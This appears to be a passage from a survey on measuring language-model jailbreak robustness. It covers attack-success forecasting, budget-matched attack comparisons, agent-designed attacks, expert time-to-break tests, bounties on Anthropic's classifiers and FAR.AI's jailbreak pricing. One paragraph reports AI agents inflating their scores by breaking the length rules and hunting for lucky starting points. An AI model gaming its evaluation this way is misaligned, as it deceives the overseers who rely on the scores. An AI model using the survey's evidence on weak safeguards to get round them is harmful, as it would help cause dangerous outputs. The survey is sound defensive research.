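If the values of $\theta$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this share would be $1/(N+1)$, or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

Their forecasting method, SABER, assumes that the values of $\theta$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The tester makes $n$ attempts on every request, fits the curve, and forecasts success after a larger number of attempts:

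$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a tiny chance of succeeding on each attempt. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast success rate is 88% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's true success rate was the rate seen in the test, had an average error of 12.04 points. It did badly because it assumed that if all 100 attempts at a request failed, every later attempt would fail too.

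SABER's forecast was too low for nine of the 12 combinations, by up to six points, so a defender relying on it would usually have been too optimistic. The choice of judge sometimes affected the measured success rate more than the forecasting error did. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the random-changes attack succeeded on 97.6% of requests after 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that gives 1,000 harmless answers to a request still has a 63% chance of being counted as broken.

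The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three tests, SABER's estimate for reaching 95% success was within 20% of the true number.

### Requests that may never yield

Under a Beta distribution, no request has a success probability of exactly zero, so SABER forecasts that success will eventually reach 100%, whatever the result of the short test. But some requests may be unbreakable for a particular attack, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues therefore gave a second version of the formula, in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never be broken and success levels off at $1-\pi$.

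Suppose that half of the requests yield with probability 0.01 on each attempt and the other half never do. After 100 attempts, the overall success rate is

$$0.5\times\left(1-0.99^{100}\right)\approx 31.7\%,$$

and it levels off at 50%. Now suppose instead that the stubborn half do yield, but only once in 100,000 attempts:

| Attempts per request | Success if the stubborn half never yield | Success if they yield once in 100,000 attempts |
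|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

A test of 100 attempts can't distinguish these cases. Doubling from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 hardly helps, because success in the second case rises only from 50.5% to 51.0%, or one more request in a test of 200. Yet an attacker with unlimited time would break half of the requests in the first case and all of them in the second.

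The same problem affects any forecast of this kind. Requests on which the attack succeeds far less than once in $n$ attempts will almost always show no successes in a test of $n$ attempts, but they determine what happens when $N$ is very large. The forecaster has to guess how many of these requests there are from the ones on which the attack did succeed. SABER's estimate worked well from 100 attempts to 1,000, but that doesn't show it would work from 100 to a million.

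Other researchers have found cases that the formula fits poorly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to an attack that combines several techniques. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many had not succeeded after 100, and no single Beta distribution could describe both groups. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Others had reported that at large N the number of requests that have not yet succeeded starts to fall exponentially, but *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this may come from the limited size of the test sets. Once every request in a finite set except the hardest has succeeded, all that is left to measure is the chance that the hardest has not, which falls exponentially with N.

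### The worst query among many

SABER forecasts an average over a list of requests. The developer of a widely used model may care more about the single most dangerous query among the millions that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts this worst case using extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

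For each query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful output. This gives useful information even when no harmful output appears in the test, because one in a million is much more worrying than one in a trillion. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, their formula amounts to

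$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k},$$

with $c$ and $k$ fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose $Q$ is one in a million for $n=100$ and one in 10,000 for $n=1{,}000$. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast for 10,000 queries is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more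 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the worst ten.

That may be accurate enough to warn a developer that a rare failure is likely to appear after release. But the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and attackers don't adapt. The worst of 90,000 randomly generated queries may be much less dangerous than one that a skilled attacker spent a week on. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its test and deployment queries came from a single pool of 7,725.

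Jones and colleagues also discussed deliberately searching for the worst query instead of forecasting from random ones. They pointed out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in normal use, and can miss others because it covers the wrong queries or gets stuck. Forecasting avoids both problems, but gives little information about someone who is trying to cause the failure.

### Different attacks on equal budgets

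Success rates for different attacks are hard to compare because researchers usually report them at different budgets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 published attacks on 200 harmful requests, with a limit of 100 calls to the target model per request. The paper counted calls because anyone can observe them, whereas companies rarely reveal how much computation their models use. The number of calls also matters to a real attacker, since providers limit how fast users can send them and may suspend suspicious accounts.

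These are the results for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | The harder of two gpt-oss models | Average over five models | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 71.0% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 22.5% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 3.9 |

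On the harder gpt-oss model (gpt-oss is a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published), Rainbow Teaming made 20,000 calls without success. A forecast based on this attack alone would have stayed at zero, but ReNeLLM broke 97% of the same requests on the same model, using about seven calls per request. Similarly, the 50% plateau in the worked example above shows the limit of one method, and another method may break the remaining requests quickly.

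The ranking of attacks also changes with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. That final gap is only nine requests, so some of it could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack that led after one attempt had fallen behind by the 15th, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 75.2%, compared with 92.6% for the other attack. A tester who tries several attacks briefly and continues only with the early leader may therefore choose the wrong one.

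Calls to the target are only part of an attack's effort. ReNeLLM needs few of them because it uses a second language model to rewrite each request, often many times, before sending anything to the target. He et al. counted calls to the two models separately and found that none of the attacks driven by a language model made the fewest calls of both kinds. More elaborate attacks weren't always stronger. A set of eight fixed templates, which uses no second model, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests, more than every automated attack except ReNeLLM.

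### Pooling the known attacks

Since no one attack is always strongest, a tester can run many and keep the best result for each input. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale. They split well-known attacks on classifiers into interchangeable parts, such as the measure of error an attack tries to increase and the rule for choosing its next step. Recombining the parts gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

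Sheatsley and colleagues then defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, an imaginary attacker who always uses whichever of the 576 attacks does best on a given budget, counting both the size of the change to the input and the computing time. Suppose one attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy on a small budget and 40% on a large one, while another leaves 70% and 20%. The imaginary attacker would use the first attack on the small budget and the second on the large one, leaving 60% and 20%. By construction, none of the 576 can beat it. They found that the attack that came closest depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the classifier had undergone adversarial training, so a tester who tried only a few favourites could easily miss the best one.

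AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, turns the same idea into a score. As *Adversarial Frontiers* explains, it runs a pool of attacks and records the smallest change that any of them needs to fool the model on each image. These smallest changes give a curve of accuracy against ε, which serves as the pool's estimate of the worst case. The score for a single attack is

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\text{area the attack removes from under the accuracy curve}}{\text{area the whole pool removes}}$$

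An attack scores 100% if it matches the best of the pool at every ε.

*Adversarial Frontiers* uses this score to choose combinations of attacks for testers with limited computing time. With 4,000 passes through the model per image, the combination for the ℓ∞ measure scored between 98.5% and 99.8% on 13 defences that were not used to choose it. With 12,000 passes, it scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. So a tester can get close to the pool's best result with a third of the passes and report the size of the gap.

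But the score only measures distance from the best attack in the pool. If the pool's smallest successful change to an image is 6/255, an attack that also finds 6/255 gets the full score for that image, even if a later attack succeeds with 2/255. The ℓ∞ pool contained three basic algorithms, all gradient-based, with restarts and other variations. A defence that masks its gradients could weaken all of them, and the scores could still be close to 100%.

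Some evidence suggests that known attacks would find few further weaknesses in well-studied image classifiers. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), running 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by less than one percentage point. But many of these attacks build on the same few ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how the defences would perform against an attack based on a new idea.

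### Attacks designed by AI agents

A tester could check how much a pool of attacks misses by giving someone new a fixed computing budget and asking for a better attack. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment like this, with AI agents as the designers. The agents had the code and results of 33 existing attacks on language models. In each of about 100 rounds, they wrote a new attack algorithm, tested it, and used the result to design the next one. The attacks all need access to the target's internal calculations, so they don't work directly on a model that users can reach only through a company's website.

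The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model for filtering unsafe messages. The researchers tested the finished attacks on 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't used, and limited every attack to $3\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per request. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of the requests, and the best agent-written one on 80%. A second, independent run reached 75% with a very different algorithm.

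With 40 requests, these figures correspond to 19, 32 and 30 successes. The researchers picked the best algorithm from each run by its score on these same requests, which probably inflates the result slightly, although the best existing method had a similar advantage. The 47.5% is for one method alone, and an attacker who tried all 33 on every request might have done better. Even so, a tester with ample computing power who relied on the strongest published method would have underestimated the filter's weakness by about 30 percentage points.

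The second target was a version of Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. The agents developed their attacks on three unrelated models, trying to make them produce random strings of text. The best of these attacks then succeeded on Meta SecAlign in all 50 tests, while the best existing method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

Most of the improvement came from recombining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and were mostly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. This suggests that an attacker can beat the published methods without a breakthrough, and that Sheatsley and colleagues were right to treat combinations as distinct attacks. The agents did much worse without the library of existing methods. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error that the attacks try to minimise to 0.12 with the full library,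 but only to 2.12 when it started with one method and internet access.

The limit of $3\times10^{17}$ operations covers running an attack but not designing it. Bernstein and Lange found the same gap in definitions of cipher security. Here, the design work took fairly little computation. A hundred trials at $10^{15}$ operations each total $10^{17}$, a third of what one finished attack could use on a single request, though this excludes the computation needed to run the agents.

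The agents sometimes improved their scores without improving the attack. In one run, after about 95 rounds, Claude began using attack texts longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. This lowered the error on the training request but didn't help on the held-out ones. Testers who use agents this way need fresh test cases and a separate check that the attack obeyed the threat model.

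In 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether agents could break image defences without human help, using AutoAdvExBench, their benchmark of 75 defences. *Claudini* reports that the best agents broke 21% of the defences from real research and 75% of those written as hacking exercises. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 21% probably understates what they can do now.

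Researchers can count attempts of the same kind and extrapolate from them, at least over a limited range, but nobody has a comparable formula for new ideas. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what agents can discover, partly because each agent had to run a whole attack before learning anything from it. It recommends that designers test every new defence against agent-written attacks as a minimum.

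## What timed and priced tests of deployed language models found

People who test the safeguards of deployed language models usually report how many hours or dollars they spent before an attack worked. Testers of image classifiers seldom need to, because they can measure robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit ε, which has no equivalent for text.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explained in *Position* that the set of possible attacks on a chatbot is limited only by the longest input the model accepts. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, but a chatbot should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the user has typed, so any text that draws out the explanation may be a real attack. The set even includes attacks that nobody wants to count, such as asking the model to repeat dangerous instructions that the user has just pasted in.

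Whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgement, and Rando and colleagues listed several problems with using another language model as the grader. Some graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's harmless. Attackers can also fool the grader. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the grader may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Human graders aren't always better, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

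With such a large attack set, an unlimited attacker would probably break every current model, and giving them all a worst-case score of zero would hide large differences between them. Measuring the hours and dollars an attack takes shows those differences, but the results depend on who is attacking. If a team breaks a model in six hours, that was enough time for people with its skills and tools, but even if the team fails, someone else may need only an hour.

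### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks new models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, in every system it had tested. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

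The time they needed varied enormously. They compared two leading models that came out six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break and the second took over 7 hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave two more comparisons from the same team:

| Comparison | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
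| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies, who leads the institute's red team, credited the progress to companies' spending on safeguards rather than to smarter models. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a general science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

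Davies also called time-to-break a "pretty rough metric". One reason it is rough is that the 10-minute break used a publicly known vulnerability, so the measured time left out the work of discovering it. For the slower model, the testers had to develop a new attack, and the measured time included that work. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore depends on which vulnerabilities were already public.

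An hour of expert time can also include a lot of automated work. In one test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team used an algorithm that sent thousands of automated questions and prompts until the model complied. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the team developed more sophisticated attacks, so seven hours of its work in 2025 may represent a much stronger attack than seven hours in 2023.

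The time a break takes also depends on luck, so a single timed break gives only a loose idea of how long the next one would take. If breaks arrived at random, at an average rate of one every seven hours, one attempt in 20 would succeed within about 22 minutes, and one in 20 would take more than 21 hours.

The institute has since reported that its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. The Star also reports about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

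Six hours for hacking is close to the earlier figure for biology, but it might still be a large improvement in safeguards, because Davies had needed only about 10 minutes outside biology on one earlier model. The models and requests differ too much to be sure.

### Rewards for breaking Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are extra models that read a user's request and the chatbot's answer and block dangerous material. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants had to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

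About 183 people took an active part in the test. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and surveys that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions, even though to count, an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000, about $20 for each estimated hour. The rate varied widely between participants, but the average is modest for skilled work, and someone with a serious use for a jailbreak might invest far more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that stronger incentives could have produced stronger attacks. The prototype was also unusually strict. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it too irritating to release.

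The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, scoring points without getting much of the information that the classifiers were supposed to block. One report appeared to answer every question, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't blame the classifiers for this, but a real attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

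Anthropic then let the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's web announcement, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it over seven days. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, so a five-day test would have missed them. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

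The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported on four later versions, with rewards of up to $35,000. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to answer all eight:

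| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, so this level of protection no longer requires refusing almost half of them.

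The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it looks in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average but, if they occur independently, one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, the average would be 1.7, and there would be one or none almost half the time. The final system may well be the most robust, but these counts can hardly distinguish it from the third. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests.

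The third system is more informative about unlimited attackers. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The safeguards were the same, so the difference came from the attackers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that had got past Constitutional Classifiers. Thousands of hours of earlier human testing had produced only one complete break.

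### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to measure robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies. They started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

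The harmful requests came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests from a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

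| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per universal jailbreak (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, which rarely produced a harmful answer. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

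The $58 and $278 are averages: total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker usually needs only one, so Timm and colleagues separately estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to confirm it is reliable. The estimated cost was between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model.

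These prices can vary 40-fold for the same model and domain, depending on how they are calculated. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI priced hacking requests on Grok 4.5 at $24. The estimate for the first jailbreak in that domain is $206, and it rises to $954 if the attacker skips the eight-request check and tests every combination in full. The ranking of the models barely depends on such choices, so it is more trustworthy than any of the dollar figures.

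### Where "more than $14,200" comes from

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues had no successes from which to calculate a price. They used the rule of three, a standard way to draw a conclusion from a run of failures. Suppose that a share $p$ of all the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks. The chance that $n$ random picks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ failures, set that chance to 5%:

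$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If all 1,000 attempts fail, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is at most 0.3%. If a larger share of the pool worked, at least one attempt would very probably have succeeded.

To turn this into money, suppose that $p$ is exactly 0.3%. An attacker who picks at random then needs about 334 combinations, on average, to find one that works. A full test uses 103 requests, and at about 41 cents a request (a price chosen here to match the published result) the total is

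$$334\times103\times\$0.413\approx\$14{,}200.$$

If the true share is below 0.3%, the average cost is higher. If nothing in the pool works, the attacker could keep picking forever without success, which is why Timm and colleagues wrote that an attacker might have to spend "potentially an unbounded amount more".

The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3% rate would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 1,000 failures are compatible with that many.

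Timm and colleagues also concluded that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they were 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200. The calculation doesn't support that, because $14,200 is an average. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker picking at random has a 63% chance of finding one within the first 334, and so paying less, and a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, for about $4,300. A more careful claim would be that picking at random costs at least $14,200 on average, with 95% confidence.

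Even this average seems too high for an attacker who checks combinations on eight requests first. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the preliminary check cut the typical cost from about $3,300 to $393. For the two stronger models, the published limit is $14,200 with or without the check. But if hardly any combinations pass it, the attacker will rarely pay for a full test. At the same price per request, trying 334 combinations would cost

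$$334\times8\times\$0.413\approx\$1{,}100,$$

plus about $40 to confirm the one that works. The limit apparently includes a full test of nearly every combination, which a sensible attacker would avoid.

The limit is also $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reflects what 1,000 failures can establish and is of little use for comparing the models that reached it.

### Successes that the grader missed

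All of this assumes that the 1,000 failures were graded correctly. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human labels for 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the true successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

A miss rate of 23.6% can hide far more than 23.6% of the universal jailbreaks, because an attack has to reach 75% to count. Suppose the misses occur at random and an attack really works on 90% of requests. The grader would give it, on average,

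$$0.90\times0.764+0.10\times0.023\approx69\%,$$

so it would usually fail. To score 75% on average, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests.

In biology, the grader missed a third of the true successes. If the misses were random, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and have only about an 8% chance of reaching 54 out of 72. This could help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, even for the two weaker models. However, the estimate comes from only 60 true successes, and the misses can't be entirely random, because the expert attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

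The grader's mistakes probably matter less for the strongest models. The researchers had people label 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks after a second review. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of such responses that were harmful is about 1.5%. But the responses came from a broad mix of attacks, so the check could easily have missed a single rare attack that works nearly every time.

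Results also depend on the questions and on what counts as a failure. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models on that test. FAR.AI sent the same model 72 biology requests ten times each and recorded no harmful answer. Both results can be right because a model can withhold dangerous details without refusing outright, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards before release.

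### What a better attacker would pay

The rule of three applies only to attackers who pick at random from the same pool, which a more skilled attacker doesn't do. On Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's program had to try about 16 random combinations for every universal jailbreak, while more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program needed about 56 and the expert about two. The saving in money would be smaller than the saving in attempts, because the attacker must still confirm that a promising attack is reliable, and the expert's time costs money.

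The expert's 500 combinations all failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence in those models' favour. But one person chose them all, had to divide them evenly among 23 basic strategies, and didn't tailor them to a particular model.

Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack based on the target's responses, because running them for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They noted that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. An adaptive search costs more than one try with a fixed prompt, but it may need far fewer starting points. The attacker's total cost could therefore be higher or lower than $14,200, and we can't determine which from the random picks. FAR.AI acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

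Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the cost can be lower. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 with either set of attacks, but the institute had earlier taken six hours to develop one for hacking. At $500 an hour, that would be $3,000 of an expert's time. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests and the $3,000 leaves out the cost of building the team's skills and tools.

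OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost nearly 50 times the $14,200 in FAR.AI's table. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report, the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

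## What real attackers and real accidents look like

In all of these tests, a company, government body or research group asked people to attack. Real attackers choose their own targets, pay their own costs and stop when the work no longer seems worthwhile. Evidence about how hard they try is patchy, but security researchers have estimated it for password guessing.

### Two kinds of password guesser

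An online guesser uses the same login page as everybody else, so the server can slow the guesses down or block them. An offline guesser has stolen the server's file of scrambled passwords (hashes) and can test guesses as fast as the hardware allows. In *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot give rough estimates that an online guesser will try at most about $10^6$ passwords per account and a serious offline guesser at least about $10^{14}$, which is 100 million times as many.

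*Pushing on String* argues that extra password strength inside this gap is wasted, because no guessing attack stops there. There are $26^6$, or about 309 million, passwords of six random lowercase letters, so an online guesser with a million tries has a 0.3% chance of finding the right one, and an offline guesser is certain to. With eight letters there are 209 billion, and the offline guesser still finds it, so the user has more to remember and has gained almost nothing. Eleven random letters would cut the offline guesser's chance to about 3%.

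Password strength can also be wasted because an attacker doesn't need every account. In one corporate network of more than 100,000 machines, 98.1% gave an intruder a way to take over 1,000 others. *Pushing on String* therefore suggests that an attacker who controls a tenth of a company's accounts effectively controls them all, so strong passwords on the other 90% protect very little. Strict password rules don't keep attackers below that tenth. At one university with such rules, 48% of passwords fell within $10^{14}$ guesses. The paper expresses more confidence in limits on login attempts, lists of banned passwords, and hashes that take longer to compute. It also notes that offline attacks were possible in only a minority of recently reported breaches.

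An attacker with unlimited time guesses all of these passwords, so assuming one doesn't help an administrator choose between them. Similarly, raising the price of a jailbreak from $58 to $278 stops only attackers whose budgets lie between the two figures, and we would need estimates like the ones for passwords to know how many there are. A similar gap may exist between people who have to query a company's chatbot and people who have downloaded a model's weights.

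### Attacks on deployed machine learning

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, compared real attacks with the rules assumed in well over fifty papers on defences. Under those rules, the attacker may change a randomly chosen input by at most ε, often too little for anyone to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, but found no compelling example.

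People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and their viewers accept the worse picture. Spammers make their images from scratch. Malware authors can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still does its job. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This works against every classifier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

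This criticism is about the attack set, not the attacker's effort. In the standard research setting, the attacker has endless patience but very few permitted actions. The real attackers in these examples have limited patience but a wide choice of actions, so a defence that does well in the research setting could still do badly against them.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how much effort real attackers put in. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training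 data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion tricks that had been around for decades.

That is useful evidence about ordinary phishing, but the sample can't rule out better attackers, because a page that the detector confidently accepted would never have been among the uncertain cases. The incident database likewise contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

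Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the ranking might well have been different if the organisers had counted working hours. Research papers rarely measure this kind of effort. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

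Deployed systems can also be harder to attack than the models inside them. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. It is hard for an attacker to learn from each attempt because the response comes late and reflects several layers at once. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found something similar for image classifiers offered as cloud services. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but attacks on real services did less well, because common mistakes in their experiments had made the attacks look more efficient than they were.

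Some attacks cited as real-world cases involved no real attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real system without malice, and in others, success wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no observations of its own.

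### A claim that no test can refute

Cormac Herley, who co-wrote the password research, thinks that security experts too often defend their advice with claims that nobody could prove wrong. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but nothing we observe can show that it is secure, because a break-in may still be to come. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

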